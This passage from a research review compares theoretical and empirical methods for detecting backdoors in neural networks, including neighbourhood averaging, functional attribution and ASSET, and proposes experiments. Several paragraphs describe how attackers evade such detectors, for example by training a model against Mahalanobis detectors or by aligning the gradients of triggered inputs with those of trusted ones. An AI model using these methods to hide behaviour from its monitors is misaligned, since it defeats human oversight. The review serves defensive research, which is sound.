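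They then ran 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four types of network. Good results on simple data often didn't carry over to harder data. A defence called PDB kept accuracy at about 99% on MNIST while holding the attack's success rate below 10%, but it failed completely on ImageNet-1K. Only one defence worked well on ImageNet-1K, and the others let the attack through, ruined the network's accuracy or failed to finish. When they repeated a single test ten times, the attack's success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

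Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they say probably made some defences look worse than they are. They tested only on images and covered fewer than a tenth of the defences they reviewed. Their results show that a high score on small images is weak evidence of how well a defence works on larger ones, but can't be used to predict how well functional attribution would do.

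By this review's standards, Keenan and colleagues' evaluation is better than most. It covers images and text, uses the same settings for every image dataset and reports running times. But all the image results in the main comparison come from one type of network, ResNet-18, and the evaluation doesn't include full-sized ImageNet. The ratings table gives a single figure for each attack and dataset, with no measure of variation between runs. The comparison also leaves out BadNets, one of the most commonly tested attacks, because Keenan and colleagues couldn't reproduce its published success rates.

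The most important missing test is one against an attacker who knows how the detector works. The detector assumes that anomalies depend on flat directions, and Keenan and colleagues test this assumption only on backdoors that nobody designed to violate it. Attackers can game that assumption, although a summary the team wrote for general readers says the detector can flag unusual outputs "without making assumptions attackers can game".

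## What theory and experiment can take from each other

Functional attribution has done well on the backdoors that Keenan and colleagues tried, but there is no proof that it will detect others. Christiano and colleagues report no experiments with the neighbourhood-averaging defence in the backdoor game, though that defence does have a proof. Both methods use variants of the network they are given, which raises the question of whether the proof could also apply to functional attribution.

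### Nearby functions and nearby weights

To make their defence practical, Christiano and colleagues propose drawing weights from a normal distribution centred on the received network's weights, as Dziugaite and Roy did in 2017 to bound the error of trained networks. Keenan and colleagues sample from a similar distribution that also favours weights with low loss on trusted data. The two methods still differ in most of the features the proof relies on.

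| | Neighbourhood averaging | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as near | Rarely giving a different output | Low loss on trusted data and a small change in the weights |
| Prior | The same whichever function the defender receives | A bell curve around the received weights |
| Decision | Accept if one sampled function gives the same output | Accept if the losses move with those of trusted examples |
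| Trigger | A random ordinary input | An input the attacker has designed |

The most serious difference between the theory and the experiments is the prior. The proof limits the attacker's effect on the neighbourhood to a factor of $e^{2m\varepsilon}$, however much the weights change, but only because the prior stays the same when the attacker replaces $f$ with $f^*$.

In functional attribution, the prior is a bell curve centred on the network's weights, so it moves when a backdoor changes them. Suppose a backdoor shifts the weights by a total distance of 0.1. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the setting used for image networks, the prior density at the backdoored weights is $e^{50}$ (about $5 \times 10^{21}$) times what it would be if the curve were still centred on the clean weights. This is true even if the clean and backdoored networks disagree on only one input. The sampled networks may therefore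 all contain the backdoor.

This would ruin the defence in the backdoor game, which rejects an input only if the sampled function changes the output, but it might not ruin functional attribution. Every sampled network might still output "safe" for the photograph with the ladder and the crate, while confidence in that answer varies across the samples independently of confidence on trusted photographs. The correlation rule uses more information from each sample, but the proof doesn't cover it.

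One could fix the prior by centring it on weights that don't depend on the backdoor, such as the weights at the start of training. The decision rule and the designed triggers would still need a new proof.

### ASSET and the search for a failing explanation

ARC's rule flags an input if some sub-explanation accounts for the trusted behaviour but not for the new output. Erik Jenner suggests that detectors without a theory of explanation could run a similar search, and gives the backdoor defence ASSET as an example.

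Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, look for poisoned examples in a training set, so that a developer can remove them and train again. The defender also has a small set of clean examples, which need no labels. In its basic form, the method trains a separate detector network by alternating two steps:

1. On a batch of clean examples, adjust the detector so that it gives every class about the same score.
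2. On a batch from the suspect training set, adjust it so that the scores differ as much as possible.

Difference is measured by the variance of the scores. Scores of 2, 2 and 2 have a variance of 0, while 5, 1 and 0 have a variance of about 4.7. Most examples in the suspect set are clean, and the two steps roughly cancel for them. Nothing cancels the second step for the poisoned examples, so their scores end up uneven.

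This basic version fails when poisoned examples are very rare. If they make up 0.05% of the training set, a batch of 200 contains one only about a tenth of the time. The basic version also fails if the attack takes a long time to learn, because the detector eventually memorises which set each example came from. All the suspect examples, including the clean ones, then get uneven scores.

Pan and colleagues therefore add an inner loop that trains a small classifier to distinguish the suspect batch from the clean one, using the outputs of a model trained on the poisoned data. The classifier can't confidently place clean examples, since they occur in both batches. The second step uses only the examples that the classifier most confidently assigns to the suspect batch. Pan and colleagues tested 56 attack settings and report that ASSET was the only method to detect poisoned examples reliably in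 all of them.

Jenner compares the detector network to a sub-explanation. Flat scores on clean examples correspond to the sub-explanation accounting for the trusted behaviour, and uneven scores on a suspect example correspond to it failing on a new input.

ARC's rule and ASSET differ in what the search may choose from. ARC warned that its rule would flag everything if the search could make exceptions for single cases, as a trained classifier can. ASSET trains a classifier, and its memorisation problem is an example of the failure ARC described.

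ASSET partly avoids this failure because the suspect set contains many clean examples, which constrain the detector. A defender checking one new input at run time has no such constraint. A version for single inputs could run the search against each new input and against held-out trusted inputs, and flag the new input only if the search succeeds much more easily on it. If the search succeeded just as easily on trusted inputs, it would be cherry-picking.

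ASSET also reveals little about mechanisms. Pan and colleagues argue that poisoned and clean examples come from distributions that don't overlap, so some classifier must separate them perfectly, but they leave open whether their procedure finds it. The same argument would apply to photographs of snowy building sites if the clean set had none, even though the network processes such photographs in the usual way. ASSET's success is therefore weak evidence for ARC's rule, weaker than the evidence its memorisation problem provides for ARC's warning.

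### Testing detectors on Read's formula

The backdoor in Read's formula can't be detected by any check that examines gates one at a time, so the formula is a useful test for detectors. One could build two small networks that compute the same function, one following Read's formula and the other following its simpler rewritten version. Only the second would have a unit that is almost never active on random inputs.

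A detector that checks units separately should catch the trigger in the second network and miss it in Read's. A detector that uses only inputs and outputs must give the trigger the same score in both. If a detector catches the trigger in Read's network with few false alarms, it is probably detecting an unusual combination of units.

Each formula has only one trigger, which is too few to measure an AUROC. However, negating some of the first $n-2$ bits wherever they appear in the backdoored formula moves the trigger to a different string ending in 1, 0 without changing the original function, $x_nx_{n-1}$. With $n = 31$, this gives more than 500 million test cases with known answers. Poor results on these cases would reveal a specific weakness in a detector, although good results would prove little about trained networks.

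### What experiments can give theory

Experiments can supply numbers that nobody knows how to derive. In the backdoor game, the defence's bound depends on how often the original and backdoored functions disagree, and on how accurate the functions near the original are. Christiano and colleagues also prove a version in which the original function is drawn from a fixed distribution instead of chosen by the attacker, so the nearby functions have to be accurate only on average. Nobody can write down the distribution of networks that ordinary training produces, but an experimenter can sample it by training many networks.

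Keenan and colleagues checked their theory's detection condition on a small digit classifier. The condition held only narrowly, and they warn that larger networks may behave differently. Repeating the check as networks grow would show whether the theory still predicts successful detection.

Experiments can also supply counterexamples, though some claims are easier to refute this way than others. A single backdoor that depended mainly on sharp directions in the weights would refute the premise that anomalies always depend on flat ones. Christiano's conjecture that some efficient algorithm can tell any two clearly different mechanisms apart is much harder to refute, because an untried detector might work on a network where every tested one has failed.

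If theorists ever produce a practical algorithm, Jenner expects benchmarks to give them somewhere to test it and something to compare it with. He also hopes that a standard collection of example problems will partly make up for the lack of a definition of an anomalous mechanism.

### Christiano's proposed experiments

In ARC's 2022 post, Christiano proposed three kinds of experiment. In the first, a defender commits to a detector, and an attacker then decides how to insert a backdoor that must barely affect the model's behaviour on clean data. If defenders reliably won, he would count that as meaningful evidence that people can distinguish mechanisms within a model.

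The backdoor game is a formal version of this contest. Keenan and colleagues ran something close to an experimental version, using a training method from Bailey and colleagues (a team that included both Jenner and ARC's Jacob Hilton). They produced their evasive language model by training in the backdoor while lowering the scores that Mahalanobis detectors at eight layers gave to triggered prompts. They also trained the model to keep its answers and internal activity on clean prompts close to the original model's.

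This training didn't target functional attribution. To evade that detector, an attacker could start from Keenan and colleagues' theory, in which the anomaly score depends on how well the loss gradients of new and trusted inputs line up. The attacker could add a training goal that aligns the gradients of triggered inputs with those of trusted ones, which would probably be much less work than running the whole detector at every training step. A fair test would also require the defender to fix the threshold in advance, which Keenan and colleagues didn't do in their image tests.

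Christiano's second proposal uses mechanisms that a model already has. Researchers choose a behaviour that two different mechanisms can produce, and give the detector a trusted set in which only one of them produces it. For instance, a language model may have a character scream because the character is scared or because the character is excited. It may also have a character give a wrong answer because the model has not learned the right one, or because it predicts that the character would lie.

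These pairs are more natural than a planted backdoor, but it is harder to be sure which mechanism is at work. Stories in which the character is plainly scared or plainly excited could make this clearer, but a detector might then react to the story's content, as earlier detectors may have reacted to the names Alice and Bob.

The third proposal is a set of toy worlds:

- In a grid of walls and movable rocks, a diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of two cameras. A robot moves first, and a robber wakes up after 200 steps. The detector has to distinguish a protected diamond from diamond-coloured objects pushed in front of the cameras and an object of the right weight pushed onto the plate.
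- In the Game of Life, a glider is a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Two sensors are 50 diagonal cells apart, so one glider triggers them 200 steps apart. The anomaly is two separate gliders that happen to have the same timing.
- A program draws an image from a string of 10,000 bits, and a network reports whether there is a square in the middle. The anomaly is four unrelated lines that happen to form one.

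Christiano expected that ordinary training could teach a network to tell these cases apart, but that anomaly detection would be a harder way to do it. He thought an anomaly detection method that succeeded would be fairly likely to also work on harder problems.

It isn't clear whether anyone has run the toy worlds or tested detectors on the natural pairs. In 2024, Jenner still listed a benchmark of natural pairs as an open project. Redwood's tampering benchmark also involves misleading measurements, but it uses generated stories, where it is harder to work out what the model should be computing.

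### How to divide the effort

ARC wanted an "indefinitely scalable" method, meaning it would keep working however capable models became. Christiano argued in 2022 that existing models posed hard problems in anomaly detection but no hard cases of eliciting latent knowledge. A detector could therefore pass every available test and still fail on a model that understands far more than its overseers. Models have since become much more capable, so this argument may be weaker now. Christiano was also keen on experiments, which he thought might suggest a scalable method or produce a method good enough for realistic networks. He expected many groups to pursue them for their own reasons.

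Jenner and his co-authors argue for building benchmarks of increasing difficulty alongside ARC's work. They think standard machine learning methods could make steady progress, and that researchers who study backdoors or adversarial examples could contribute even if they don't care about catastrophic risks. They also considered the field badly neglected.

Jenner and his co-authors discuss an objection that would leave little room for experiments on anomaly detection. The objection is that in the short term it may be enough to limit the damage an untrusted AI can do, which is called AI control, and that in the long term only a method that works in the worst case may be good enough. They support both approaches, but reply that experiments are still worth adding because so few people are doing them. ARC has since mostly set anomaly detection aside, so the benchmarks now have less theoretical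 work to complement.

Theorists and experimenters may both be studying the wrong problems. If benchmarks poorly represent realistic cases, researchers might improve their scores without solving the real problem, which Jenner considers a significant risk. Theory has a similar weakness, because a deceptive model probably wouldn't have the backdoor game's random trigger or scrambled circuit.

Working on theory and experiment in parallel doesn't remove this risk, because both rely heavily on planted backdoors. If a real anomaly used the same parts of the network as normal behaviour but produced a different result, both could miss it. This is a good reason to prioritise the natural pairs and the toy worlds over another benchmark of planted triggers, even though their results would be harder to interpret.

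### A proposal for a joint study

A proposed study would compute a proved limit on a detector's error and measure its actual error on the same small network.

The network could be similar to Keenan and colleagues' digit classifier, with about 12,500 weights, but with only two outputs, "even" and "odd". Let the input distribution be a fixed set of 10,000 images that the network didn't train on, all equally likely. The study would then run as follows:

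1. Train the original network $f$.
2. Draw one of the 10,000 images at random as the trigger. Alter $f$ until it gives the wrong output on the trigger but changes its output on at most ten of the images, so that $\varepsilon = 0.001$.
3. Sample networks near $f$ and near the altered network $f^*$, using the same prior for both. The prior could be a bell curve around the weights from which training started.
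4. Compute the limit from the networks near $f$. Then measure how often the one-draw rule makes a mistake on clean and backdoored pairs.
5. Repeat with several hundred triggers and several attacks, including one trained to evade the rule.

Sampling by small steps requires a smooth measure of disagreement. One could use the average probability that a sampled network assigns to the answer the received network rejected. Changing the received network's outputs on a share $\varepsilon$ of the images changes this average by at most $\varepsilon$, so the proof by Christiano and colleagues still holds. The usual training loss wouldn't work, because a single image can change it by an unlimited amount.

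If networks sampled near $f$ disagree with it on a share $a$ of the images, the one-draw rule fails with probability at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}a$. With $m = 250$ and $a = 10\%$, this bound is about 16%. However, $a$ might well be higher, because $m$ acts roughly like a number of training examples, and 250 is few for this task. The bound stays below 50%, the failure rate of a coin flip, as long as $a$ is below about 30%.

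A real defender wouldn't have $f$. If networks sampled near the received function disagree with it on a share $a'$ of the images, applying the same argument twice gives a limit of $e^{4m\varepsilon}(a' + \varepsilon)$. With $a' = 10\%$, the limit is about 27%. Neither limit depends on the VC dimension, which made the earlier bounds useless for real networks.

| Computed limit | Measured error | What it would show |
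|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Below the limit | The theory gives a meaningful guarantee for this network and random triggers |
| Above 50% | Low | The defence benefits from some structure that the theory doesn't use |
| Above 50% | High | Networks near $f$ are too inaccurate to be useful |
| Below 50% | Clearly above the limit | The sampling has gone wrong, since the proof rules this out |

The researchers would then turn this defence into functional attribution one change at a time. They would first move the prior to the received weights, then replace the one-draw rule with loss correlations, and finally replace random triggers with a fixed pattern. If the error jumped after one of these changes, theorists would know which gap matters most. If the error fell when correlations replaced the one-draw rule, they would have reason to look for a proof about correlations.

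Among work from 2025 and 2026, Keenan and colleagues' experiment on the digit classifier seems to come closest to this, because it compares a theory with measurements on a network small enough to analyse in full. But their condition predicts only which inputs will have higher correlations, so it sets no limit on the error rate, and their trigger is a fixed noise pattern.
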